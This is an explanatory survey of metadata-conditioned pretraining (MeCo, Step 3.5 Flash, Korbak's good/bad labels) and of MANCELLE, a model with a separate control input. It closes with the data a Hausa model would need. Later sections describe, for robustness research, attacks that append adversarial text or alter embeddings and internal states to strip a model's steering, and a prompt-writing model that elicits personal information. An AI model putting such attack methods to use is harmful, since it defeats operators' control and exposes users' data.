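CTRL used labels to control its output. Since 2025, researchers have used similar labels mainly to help models learn more from each token of pretraining. This technique, called metadata conditioning, places information about each document before its text during pretraining. The best-known version is MeCo, which Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. In their main experiment, a model trained with web addresses matched one trained on 50% more text without them. Users can also steer the finished model with an address, so control adds almost nothing to the cost of training. However, later experiments leave the size of the saving in doubt, and only someone who is already pretraining a model can benefit from it.

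### Addresses first, plain text last

For the first 90% of training, MeCo puts a line with only the site's domain name, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", in front of each document. For the last 10%, which Gao and colleagues call the cooldown, the documents have no labels. The cooldown is part of the same run, so it adds no training time.

The loss has the same form as CTRL's, with the address in place of the control code and no condition during the cooldown. It covers only the document's tokens, because Gao and colleagues found in early tests that training the model to predict the address as well slightly lowered benchmark scores.

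With the cooldown, the model doesn't need a code every time it generates text, as CTRL did. To test this, the researchers trained several versions of a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, each in a different way. They then tested the versions on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, using prompts with five worked examples and no address.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.7 |
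| Labels throughout | 50.3 |
| 90% labelled and 10% plain, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| Labels, then 10% plain text (MeCo) | 56.7 |
| Labels, then 20% plain text | 56.8 |
| Labels, then 30% plain text | 56.2 |

A model trained only on labelled text does badly without a label. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it scored 37.2, compared with 64.8 for the model trained without labels. Training on 16 billion tokens of unlabelled text at the end fixed this.

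### The evidence for a saving of a third

Gao and colleagues tried four sizes of model and three collections of web pages.

| Parameters | Collection | Tokens | No labels | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 160 billion | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 160 billion | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
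| 3 billion | DCLM | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |

The 33% figure comes from the fourth row alone. The unlabelled model also scored 56.7 when the researchers trained it on 240 billion tokens, but that took 2,304 H100 GPU-hours, compared with 1,536 for MeCo.

MeCo scored higher in all six comparisons, which would happen about one time in 64 if labels made no difference. The size of the saving is less certain because Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each experiment. They estimated the effect of chance by repeating the last tenth of the unlabelled run with different text, which gave a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Scores would probably vary more between runs that differed from the beginning.

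Most of the gain also comes from two of the ten benchmarks, OpenBookQA (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). On the other eight, MeCo's average gain was 0.2 points, while training on the extra 80 billion tokens gained 0.5. This comparison is bound to make MeCo look worse because it leaves out its best results, but MeCo's 5.2-point lead on OpenBookQA may be partly luck. The unlabelled model's score there had fallen from 50.2 after 48 billion tokens to 46.0 at the end.

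The intermediate scores suggest a somewhat smaller saving. MeCo passed the unlabelled model's final score between 112 and 128 billion tokens, using 20% to 30% fewer tokens. This may understate the benefit, because the adjustments made in training shrink towards the end of a run, which tends to raise scores, and MeCo had not yet reached that point.

The saving applies to benchmark scores but not to perplexity. On plain text, MeCo's perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the unlabelled model and 12.9 for the longer run.

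In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. MeCo averaged 46.7 across nine benchmarks, the same as ordinary training. The researchers suggest that differences in data, models or testing software may explain the lack of improvement. They then put full addresses in front of 90% of the text and mixed the plain 10% in throughout training. That model scored 47.8, and it matched the final score of ordinary training after 60 billion tokens, 40% fewer. Both teams found that addresses help, but they disagree about the cooldown, which Gao and colleagues found slightly better than mixing.

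### Random strings work as well as addresses

Labels seem to help a model learn even when they don't name the site. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a", the score was still 56.7. Such a string shows only which documents come from the same site.

The benefit therefore seems to come from grouping documents. Labels that grouped them very coarsely, by web address endings such as "org", brought the score to only 56.2. Labeling just the most common sites and marking the rest "unknown" did little better, at 56.3 to 56.4. Using short topics written by another language model as labels, such as "technology leader biography", gave a score of 56.6.

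Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations, neither of which they tested. The model may learn which groups contain useful text and give them more weight, or it may simply represent the corpus in a more organised way.

A developer who wants control as well as cheaper training needs labels that people can read. A user can type "en.wikipedia.org" or make up a plausible address, but can't guess the random string that stands for an encyclopedia.

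### Which labels help, and where to put them

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of label in the same set-up as *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. It also tested putting the label after the text and including it in the loss, so that the model has to predict the label from the document. The researchers hoped this would train the model to summarise the document internally.

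Ordinary training scored 46.7 on the nine benchmarks.

| Label | Possible values | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full web address | unlimited | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Educational quality, coarse | 3 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Educational quality, fine | about 25 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, coarse | 576 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, fine | unlimited | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Models trained with web addresses or fine quality scores placed before the text matched ordinary training after 60 billion tokens, and those trained with fine topic labels matched it after 80 billion. Coarse labels brought no saving. When labels were placed after the text, the best ones saved about 20%, but labels in that position can't control the text because it comes before them.

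The researchers conclude that a label must be fine-grained to be useful. Most of the table fits that conclusion, but a label with 25 possible quality scores helped, while one with 576 combinations of topic and format did not, so the number of values can't be the whole explanation. When the label came after the text, the fine quality score did worse than the coarse one. The researchers suspect that the model focused too much on predicting the exact score.

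Adding more labels does not always help. A model given both the address and the fine quality score learned faster at first but lost this advantage by the end of training. A model given only the domain name scored 47.2, and one given only the rest of the path scored 46.9, so both parts of the address helped.

These differences are small. The scores that beat ordinary training are averages of three runs, but the baseline appears to be a single run, so an unlucky baseline run would make every label look better. Training with the same five blank tokens in front of every document also scored 47.1, so some of the benefit may have little to do with the information in a label.

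Some labels also take more compute to produce than others. An address comes with every page in a web crawl, while the fine topics come from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had to process the documents first. Gao and colleagues spent about 1,500 GPU-hours generating their topics, nearly as much as on training the 1.6-billion-parameter model. But the compute needed for labelling depends on the corpus, not on the model trained on it. Doubling their figure for 80 billion tokens gives about 7,800 GPU-hours to train an eight-billion-parameter model on 160 billion. A saving of 20% would roughly offset the compute spent on the topics. For a larger model, the saving could be well above that amount if the percentage stayed the same, but none of these experiments tested this.

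### Choosing or inventing an address

Web addresses still affect a MeCo model's performance after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues made up an address for each kind of benchmark, such as "www.factquizmaster.com" for science questions, without trying alternatives. These addresses raised the average score from 56.7 to 57.2 for MeCo, but only from 55.7 to 55.8 for the model trained without labels.

The choice of address had more effect when the prompt contained no worked examples. The researchers compared the addresses of two real sites, a trivia site for children and 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

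| Benchmark | No address | boards.4chan.org | www.factmonster.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 69.6 | 66.7 | 70.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 43.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7 | 53.6 | 60.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 48.4 | 47.8 | 52.4 |

The trivia site probably helped because its pages contain questions with correct answers. The address also indicates what kind of text should follow when the prompt contains no examples.

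To measure harmful output, the researchers generated 4,096 short texts from each model and scored them with Detoxify, a classifier trained on nearly two million comments. Putting "en.wikipedia.org" in front lowered the average toxicity of both models, but more for MeCo. They describe MeCo's toxicity with the address as several times lower than that of the unlabelled model without it. The models had no other prompt, so the address mostly replaced a random sample of the web with encyclopedia articles. The test doesn't show how the model would respond to a prompt that invites abuse.

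Labels that do nothing for training can still be good for control. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found this with the coarse topics and formats. They used a method that exaggerates the effect of a label. If $s_{\text{label}}$ is the model's score for a token with the label and $s_{\text{none}}$ its score without one, the software uses

$$s = s_{\text{none}} + \gamma\,(s_{\text{label}} - s_{\text{none}}).$$

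Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary labelled generation, and a larger value strengthens the label's effect. Like GeDi's guide, this method needs two runs per token, but here the same model does both.

The researchers had GPT-4o rate continuations of 50 prompts about health from 1 to 10. The rating was 8.0 without a label, 8.3 with the label "Topic: Health, Format: Knowledge Article", and 9.1 with that label and $\gamma$ at 1.5. A model pretrained without labels scored 7.7 with the same label and $\gamma$. The ratings are for qualities such as correctness and relevance, so they measure control only indirectly. A more direct demonstration used the label for a personal blog about fashion with $\gamma$ at 4, and the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

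*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) measured how much of this kind of control depends on pretraining. The researchers trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without the address, country and continent of each article. They then asked the models 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. They asked each question with one country and then another, and a model passed if its preference shifted towards the right answer both times.

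| Parameters | Pretrained without labels | Pretrained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Both models received the country and continent in the prompt. Labelled pretraining helped, but at three billion parameters the model trained without labels made almost 90% as many switches as the labelled one. Tripling model size helped far more than adding labels.

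### Step 3.5 Flash

In February 2026 the Chinese company StepFun described *Step 3.5 Flash*, a much larger model trained with labels. It has 196 billion parameters, of which it uses 11 billion for each token, and its pretraining covered about 17.6 trillion tokens. StepFun put a readable line in front of each text with its content type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source.

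Unlike Gao and colleagues, StepFun began by training the model to predict the labels too. For a label $m$ and a text $x$, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log p(m_i \mid m_{<i}) - \sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid m, x_{<i}).$$

After about 3.8 trillion tokens, or 22% of pretraining, StepFun dropped the first sum, so the model no longer had to predict the labels, although they stayed in front of the texts. StepFun describes no equivalent of MeCo's cooldown.

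StepFun made this change because it hypothesized that the model had by then learned to use the labels, so further training was better spent on the text. It relies on earlier research for the idea that labels speed up learning.

StepFun reports the training loss at every step, marking where the change took place, and benchmark scores for the finished model. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, the pretrained model scored 31.6%, higher than the score of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with about three times as many parameters. None of these results measures the effect of the labels separately. The loss curve can't show the effect of dropping the first sum, because from that point it averages over different tokens. The benchmark scores reflect every choice StepFun made, including its data and its new attention layers. StepFun compared several designs for those layers in separate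 training runs, but reports no such comparison for the labels.

Pretraining Step 3.5 Flash took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, at six operations per active parameter per token. If labels saved a tenth of that, the saving would be about 28 times the higher estimate for CTRL's entire pretraining. But Step 3.5 Flash was trained on 110 times as many tokens as MeCo's main model, and an advantage that appears early in training can shrink later, as it did with the combined labels in *Beyond URLs*. Step 3.5 Flash shows that a developer can use labels throughout a very large run and get a strong result, but it is unknown whether the labels reduced the computation needed.

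### A short prompt and a long one

Higuchi and colleagues showed with artificial grammars that labels can also do harm. A model trained with labels gets less practice at guessing what kind of text it is continuing, but more at continuing text of a known kind.

Suppose one model was trained without labels and another with them. In the made-up numbers below, a continuation counts as right only if the model guesses the right kind of text and then continues it correctly.

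| | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Continues correctly, given the right guess | 80% | 90% |
| Guesses right from a short prompt | 90% | 50% |
| **Right continuation, short prompt** | **72%** | **45%** |
| Guesses right from a long prompt | 99% | 99% |
| **Right continuation, long prompt** | **79%** | **89%** |

A long prompt contains so many clues that even a poor guesser gets it right, and then the better predictions pay off.

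The experiments followed this pattern. Five two-way choices defined each grammar, and a label could reveal some or all of them. With a five-token prompt, models trained with labels for three choices completed 7% of strings grammatically, compared with 81% for models trained without labels. With ten tokens, the three-choice models did better than the unlabeled ones, 88% to 83%, but models trained with labels for all five choices reached only 74%. Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recover the choices from the models' internal states. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with labels for three or five choices.

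The loss immediately after a five-token opening fits the explanation less well. A model that can't tell the grammars apart should be worse at predicting the next token, yet the loss was 0.887 for every model. Grammatical accuracy is a strict measure, since one wrong token makes the whole string count as wrong, but that alone hardly explains a fall from 81% to almost zero.

On real text, training with labels helped when prompts were long and did not lower scores when they were short. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with URLs scored 47.8, against 46.7 for ordinary training, when the prompt contained five worked examples. Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. Even a bare question is usually longer than five tokens and makes its subject clear, so the model has little to guess. MeCo's main results all use prompts with five examples, where labels should look best.

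### Who gets the saving

A developer pretraining a model on web pages can add each page's address with little extra processing. If an address takes ten tokens and a page takes a thousand, the addresses add about 1% to the training text. Even a 5% saving in training would more than offset that. Without any saving, the developer would still gain a way to control the generated text, as Salesforce did with CTRL.

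This saving isn't available for a model that has already been pretrained. Its developers can still add control by fine-tuning on labelled text, as Schiller and colleagues did in about 120 GPU-hours. Pretraining a new model just to include labels would not be worthwhile, even at a third less than the usual cost. MeCo's main model took 1,536 GPU-hours, almost 13 times as many as that fine-tuning, on much faster chips.

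A third option is to download a model that someone else pretrained with labels. Gao and colleagues have published their models, so anyone can steer one with an address without training a model themselves. But these models are small and only continue text. Most people use models further trained to follow instructions, and Gao and colleagues did not study whether steering with an address still works after that training.

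## MANCELLE: a separate input for control, learned in pretraining

MANCELLE-3B is a language model with about three billion parameters and a second input that carries only control codes. Castillo and colleagues, who described it in 2026, pretrained it from scratch to make its output controllable, whereas MeCo's developers mainly wanted more efficient training. Hostile text in the prompt disrupts MANCELLE's control far less than it disrupts an ordinary instruction. Without such text, however, the researchers got stronger control by fine-tuning an existing model to follow the same kind of request, which took a tiny fraction of the training.

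### Good and bad sentences

The method extends an earlier experiment that had only two codes. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) pretrained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. To reduce offensive language, they split the documents into sentences and scored each one with Detoxify, the classifier that Gao and colleagues later used. They put the label "good" before sentences that scored as harmless and "bad" before the rest. At generation time, the software starts the text with "good" and sets the probability of both labels to zero, so the model can't generate the "bad" label partway through.

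The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Labelling every sentence worked much better than labelling whole documents. Removing the worst documents from the corpus also reduced unwanted text, but in two of the three tasks it made the model's predictions noticeably worse by the researchers' measure of general ability. A model trained with labels can still learn from the bad sentences.

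Korbak and colleagues then tested whether the labels were needed from the start of training. They took ordinary models partway through the same training and added labels only to the remaining text. To measure how much personal information the models revealed, they counted items such as email addresses and phone numbers per character of output.

| Share of training text with labels | Personal items per character |
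|---|---|
| All of it | 0.0013 |
| The last half | 0.0018 |
| The last tenth | 0.0023 |

The model trained with labels throughout did best, but it also saw the most labelled text, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of having more labels. The models that got labels later were also at a disadvantage because the labels were new to them, and their output got worse for the first 100 million tokens after the labels were introduced, about a third of the shorter run. However, even a tenth of the training text is far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning.

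The early labels also helped against hostile prompts. A second model wrote prompts meant to draw out personal information and improved them over ten rounds. The model trained with labels throughout took ten rounds to reach the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one. Its score was still rising at the end, so the labels slowed the attack but did not stop it.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety measures began in larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. They combined several measures, including a tag from *Safety Pretraining* (2025) that marks unsafe text. During generation, software can drop any continuation after which the model assigns the tag a high probability. With this filtering, the models were safest when the measures began at the start of pretraining.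 With ordinary generation, starting after 20% or 60% of the tokens often worked better. An early start therefore seems most useful when generation relies on the tag, although here too it meant more tagged text.

### Features from another model

The codes "good" and "bad" control only one attribute. To get hundreds of codes without writing them by hand, Castillo and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract them from the internal states of another language model.

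At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a few active entries from a much larger set of features. Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, give the formula for a common version:

$$c = \text{TopK}(E(h)), \qquad \hat{h} = D(c).$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, $E$ and $D$ are linear maps that the autoencoder learns, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training minimizes $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$, the error in reconstructing $h$. Because so few entries can be active at once, many come to represent something a person can recognise, such as web addresses or legal terms. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that training a small autoencoder took under an hour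 on one graphics processor.

Researchers can steer a trained model by strengthening a feature as the model generates text, a form of activation steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that this works much better than earlier tests suggested if researchers choose the features with labelled examples, but still not quite as well as a prompt.

Tack and colleagues had already used features in pretraining. Their model predicts which features matter for the next token and inserts a compressed version of them among its internal states. With 1.38 billion parameters, it matched ordinary training on 21.5% fewer tokens, though each token took more computation. They show steering only through examples. In one, when they strengthened a feature for website addresses, the model completed a sentence about buying tickets with the name of a website.

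Castillo and colleagues instead turned the features into control codes. They started with a published autoencoder with 65,536 features for Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. They checked how often each feature occurred and had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, review the features. Removing those that were too rare, too common or impossible to interpret left 16,261. The researchers inspected 150 features themselves and agreed with the review about 80% of the time. They then grouped features with similar descriptions and kept the groups that together covered the corpus best without too many being active at once. This left 844 groups, which they call units, containing 7,208 features.

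To label a document, the software cuts it into segments of about 256 tokens and runs Gemma on each segment separately. A unit counts as active if any of its features is active anywhere in the segment. The label lists some of the most active units, typically about a dozen, and usually some inactive ones marked as negative. The label for a passage about mortgage rates might list units for loans and percentages and mark cooking as negative.

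### One-way access to the labels

MANCELLE has an encoder that processes the labels and a decoder that writes the text. Every layer of the decoder can use the encoder's output, but nothing passes from the decoder back to the encoder. In CTRL, by contrast, the control code is one token in the same sequence as the text.

A hostile sentence in the prompt therefore can't change the label's representation. It can still influence the decoder, which uses both the text and the label, so the design alone doesn't guarantee that the output will follow the label.

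Each new segment also needs a label, which the model predicts if the user doesn't supply one. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next segment's active units from the text so far, and at generation time the software feeds these predictions to the encoder. To steer the output, the user blends other labels into the predictions. At the highest strength, the user's labels replace the predictions completely. At lower strengths, part of the label still comes from the text so far, so hostile text could influence it.

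### Making the labels informative

A model learns to use a label only if the label improves its predictions. Let $C$ be the text so far, $Y$ the next segment and $F$ its label. A model that ignores the label can't reduce its average loss on the segment below the entropy $H(Y \mid C)$, which measures how uncertain the segment is given the preceding text. A model that uses the label can get down to $H(Y \mid C, F)$. The difference,

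$$I(Y; F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F),$$

is the most that the label can contribute. For the length code that failed in the CTRLsum experiments, this difference was probably close to zero.

Castillo and colleagues increased the difference by splicing documents together. At 15% of segment boundaries, the text jumps to a segment from another document. If a page about volcanoes turns into one about tax law, only the label indicates the change in advance. The negative units at these points are those that would have been active if the page had continued. In a test with smaller models, splicing made steering 12.2% stronger at the highest setting and left fluency unchanged.

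The software computes the training labels from the segment the model is trying to predict, so they contain information that won't be available in normal use. When the researchers gave an earlier version of MANCELLE the true labels during a test, it scored 92% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, because the labels revealed the answers. In normal use, the model predicts the labels itself, and they provide a means of control without adding anything it could not already work out from the text.

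### How far 844 units go

CTRL's and MANCELLE's developers both had to choose their codes before training, but MANCELLE's users can combine hundreds of units, positive and negative, to describe something that has no code of its own.

Castillo and colleagues tested two ways of translating a request into units. The first starts from 144 short texts, half of which contain the requested concept. The software compares each unit's average activity in the two halves and uses the differences as the label, without further training of the model. The second starts from a one-sentence description of the concept. The software compares this sentence with the description of each unit, then applies a small correction learned from other concepts.

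The correction made these labels much more similar to those derived from examples. For new concepts, their cosine similarity rose from 0.03 to 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same direction. Steering improved only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for presence of the concept rose from 1.10 to 1.14, though fluency rose from 0.83 to 0.93. Negation worked poorly, since a sentence describing what to avoid steered the model towards it. Reversing the signs of a positive label worked much better for avoiding a concept.

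The units also cover only what Gemma's features capture. The review removed features judged low-level, so a request about punctuation or an exact word count probably has no good match. All of the pretraining text came from FineWeb-Edu, which consists of educational web pages, so the model probably learned little about how people write in chat rooms. The large vocabulary of 844 units makes it less likely that a request falls outside the codes, but a developer who needed another unit would have to train the model further.

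### Steering without an attack

The main test used 100 concepts the researchers kept out of MANCELLE's training, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment". For each concept, the model answered ten questions unrelated to it, such as which drawers to buy for clothes, and had to work the concept into its answers. GPT-5.6 Luna scored each reply from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the question and fluency. Its concept scores matched those of human raters exactly in 60% of cases, about as often as the raters matched each other.

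The main comparison model was Pythia-2.8B, an open model pretrained on 300 billion tokens. The researchers trained it to hold a conversation, then fine-tuned two further versions on conversations in which each reply was written around a concept. One version received the concept as an instruction in the prompt, and the other as a list of MANCELLE's units.

| Model | How the user requests the concept | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
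|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B | labels from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| MANCELLE-3B | labels from a sentence | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia | instruction | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned for it | instruction | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned for it | list of units in the prompt | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | instruction | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3-3B | instruction | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

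The Pythia model fine-tuned to follow instructions did better than MANCELLE on all three measures. Castillo and colleagues point out that the comparison favours Pythia, because its instructions had the same form in training and in the test. But a developer building a real product could also use the same form in both training and deployment.

Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 are much stronger models, trained on more than ten trillion tokens. MANCELLE's lead over them in concept scores could be due to chance, and their replies were clearly more fluent. A good existing model can therefore be steered about as well with a plain instruction.

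MANCELLE also needs strong steering. Without steering, its concept score was 0.27. At half the maximum strength it was only 0.37, and most of the effect appeared when the user's labels had almost entirely replaced the model's own.

### The matched comparison at 400 million parameters

Pythia differs from MANCELLE in its training text and in many other ways. For a closer comparison, Castillo and colleagues trained a MANCELLE with 412 million parameters and an ordinary model with 399 million on the same documents.

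With labels from examples, MANCELLE scored 1.51 for the concept and 0.85 for fluency. The ordinary model scored 0.76 for the concept and 0.89 for fluency with an instruction, and 0.93 and 0.98 after a small separate fine-tuning run for each concept. Activation steering reached 1.43 for the concept, but its fluency fell to 0.05, so the replies were barely coherent. A second ordinary model, with the same decoder as MANCELLE but no encoder, gave similar results.

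This is good evidence that labelled pretraining with a separate input can produce stronger control than a prompt in a small model. Both 400-million-parameter models were fine-tuned on the conversations with steered replies, but only MANCELLE received labels for the steering. The ordinary model was trained on replies full of unexpected themes, with no instruction asking for them. The experiment did not include the method that did best at the larger size, fine-tuning with the concept in the prompt, so it doesn't show how much that method could have narrowed MANCELLE's lead.

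### Text written to remove the control

A company might set the tone or subject of a chatbot while strangers write most of the text it processes. To imitate this, Castillo and colleagues let an attacker add text to each question. The attacker tried to remove the requested concept from the reply while keeping the reply fluent. In one attack, a language model repeatedly proposed new wording and kept whatever worked. In another, the researchers trained a model to write such text. Both attackers could see only the replies.

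The first three columns of figures below cover the search for better wording. The last column shows how many successfully steered concepts the trained attacker removed.

| Model and request | Score before | Score after | Kept | Removed by the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, labels from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| MANCELLE-3B, labels from a sentence | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% | 1 of 33 |
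| Fine-tuned Pythia, instruction | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Fine-tuned Pythia, list of units | 1.26 | 0.92 | 73% | 11 of 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% | 37 of 39 |
| SmolLM3-3B, instruction | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% | 36 of 38 |

Replies score almost 0.3 without steering, so Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 had lost nearly all of their control. Both models receive the request and the attack as instructions in the same text, with the attack last.

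Against the first attack, the fine-tuned Pythia lost a larger share of its score than MANCELLE but still finished with the higher score. Against the trained attacker, MANCELLE finished higher, as Pythia's average fell from 1.65 to 1.14 and MANCELLE's only from 1.38 to 1.33. MANCELLE's advantage over fine-tuning therefore depends on how capable the attacker is.

MANCELLE-3B is a much weaker assistant than Qwen2.5, which may partly explain its resistance. An attack that asks a model to avoid a subject works best on a model that follows instructions well. Castillo and colleagues give poor instruction-following as the main reason several of their small models resisted one of these attacks about equally well. Nobody has yet built a strong assistant with a separate control input, so it is unknown whether the resistance would survive better training.

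The researchers attacked MANCELLE only at the highest strength, where the user's labels leave no room for the model's own predictions, and they limited replies to 128 tokens. The control might keep working well in long conversations, where ordinary instructions tend to lose their effect, because the software supplies a fresh label for every segment. The experiments did not test this, and they did not test safety. They measured whether a subject such as mortgages stayed in the reply, which is easier to judge than whether an attacker can get a model to produce something harmful.

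### Attackers with access to the model

Castillo and colleagues also considered an attacker who has a copy of the model and can adjust the numbers that represent the added text. Against this attacker, MANCELLE kept 81% of its concept score, and the Pythia model fine-tuned to follow instructions kept 33%. But MANCELLE also feeds extra numbers for each token directly into 14 of its layers, and when the attacker could change those too, MANCELLE kept only 28%.

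The separate input gave no particular protection against changes to the model's internal states. The researchers subtracted the direction for a concept and measured how much of the concept they could remove while the reply kept at least 80% of its fluency. In the more damaging version of this attack, MANCELLE with labels from examples lost 39% of the concept. Activation steering lost 51% to 65% on the three ordinary models, while instructions lost 10% to 16%. The researchers did not run this attack on the two fine-tuned versions of Pythia.

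This weakness may matter little for a public chatbot, because its users can't access the internal states. It matters more for a downloadable model, but anyone who can change the internal states could also change the labels.

### Lower benchmark scores

MANCELLE-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for the conversational Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen2.5. Its average over six benchmarks was 0.317, compared with Pythia's 0.338, on a scale where guessing scores about zero. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap to training on the same text almost ten times.

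The smaller models cast doubt on that explanation. The 400-million-parameter MANCELLE averaged 0.154, compared with 0.221 for the ordinary model of the same size, although both made only two or three passes through their training text. The two runs differed in a few settings, but the result suggests that the method itself reduces ability somewhat. This may be because much of MANCELLE's capacity goes into the encoder, or because the model has to rely on its own imperfect labels when it answers.

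### What MANCELLE cost

MANCELLE-3B was trained on about 500 billion tokens, drawn from 54 billion distinct ones. At six operations per parameter per token, training took at most $9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, two to four times the estimates for CTRL. That many operations would take about 11,000 GPU-hours at the speed of the LinMix run. The actual compute is lower because the encoder processes only the labels, not the text.

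Labelling took another 5% to 10% of the compute budget, and the labelled data fill 2.7 terabytes compressed. The share was this low because the software labelled each segment once and the model then trained on it about nine times. The researchers estimate that if every token had been new, labelling would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining. MeCo's web addresses came with the pages, so they took no compute to label.

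Labelling takes the same compute whatever the size of the model, as with the topics that Gao and colleagues generated, so the 50% would fall to about 5% for a model with ten times as many parameters. But Castillo and colleagues have not tried the method at that size, and they report no saving in training tokens to offset the compute spent on labelling.

MANCELLE's pretraining did not replace fine-tuning either, because the model still had to learn conversation. The fine-tuning data included the same 361,018 steered conversations that the researchers used for Pythia. Those conversations contain about 140 million tokens, less than a three-thousandth of the number used in MANCELLE's pretraining. For a developer who already has a suitable model, they are the main extra requirement of the approach that gave the strongest control when nobody was attacking.

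The researchers have released MANCELLE's trained three-billion-parameter model and the labels for its pretraining text, so anyone can try the control without training a model, or train a different model on the same text without labelling it again.

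## What the CTRL and CTRLsum recipes would need in Hausa

Between 80 and 100 million people speak Hausa, mainly in Nigeria and Niger, but little of it is online. It is a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text, few labelled datasets, or both, though Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe*, found about 40 times as much text in Hausa as in Fongbe, a language of Benin. A developer who wanted to repeat CTRL in Hausa would still have less than a hundredth of the text used to train CTRL. Repeating CTRLsum is more realistic because it requires an already trained model and a set of article-summary pairs, and Hausa has some of each.

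### Counting the text and the summaries

HPLT v2 is a large open collection of web text in many languages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that the Hausa part has 315,900 documents with 152.6 million words, or 853.5 million characters. This is about 0.85 GB, since nearly every Hausa letter takes one byte.

The main source of summaries is the BBC, which publishes news in Hausa. For *XL-Sum*, Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021) collected about a million article-summary pairs in 44 languages from BBC websites. English has 301,444 pairs and Hausa has 6,313. In their experiments, they set aside 1,000 pairs per language for development and testing, which would leave 5,313 Hausa pairs for training.

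| | English | Hausa | English ÷ Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collected for CTRL | 180 GB | 0.85 GB | 211 |
| The same text after filtering and compression | 140 GB | 0.85 GB | 164 |
| Training pairs for CTRLsum (news) | 287,113 | 5,313 | 54 |

The fairer comparison for CTRL is with the 180 GB, since the Hausa figure is for uncompressed text.

Some of the Hausa text is probably repeated. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that 17.3% of HPLT v2's Somali text is exact duplicates, even after cleaning. If Hausa has the same share, removing the duplicates would leave only 0.71 GB. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer, larger release with fewer repeated passages, whose non-English part has 13 trillion tokens, up from 7.2 trillion. If Hausa grew in proportion, it now has about 1.5 GB, still under 1% of what CTRL's developers collected. XL-Sum has grown too, according to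 *Optimizing Abstractive Summarization With Fine-Tuned PEGASUS* (2026).

### Enough text to learn the language

A model has to be able to write Hausa before anyone can control what it writes. By the lower estimate, CTRL's training covered 210 billion tokens. English words in HPLT v2 average six characters including the space, so CTRL's 180 GB of training text is about 30 billion words. At one token per word, CTRL went through that text about seven times. Training on the Hausa corpus for the same number of tokens would mean going through it almost 1,400 times.

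The first time a sentence comes up in training, the model can predict it only from what it has already learned about the language. After many repetitions, the model can lower the loss by memorising the sentence, which doesn't help with new text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over a corpus work almost as well as the same amount of new text, and that the benefit of further passes eventually falls to zero.

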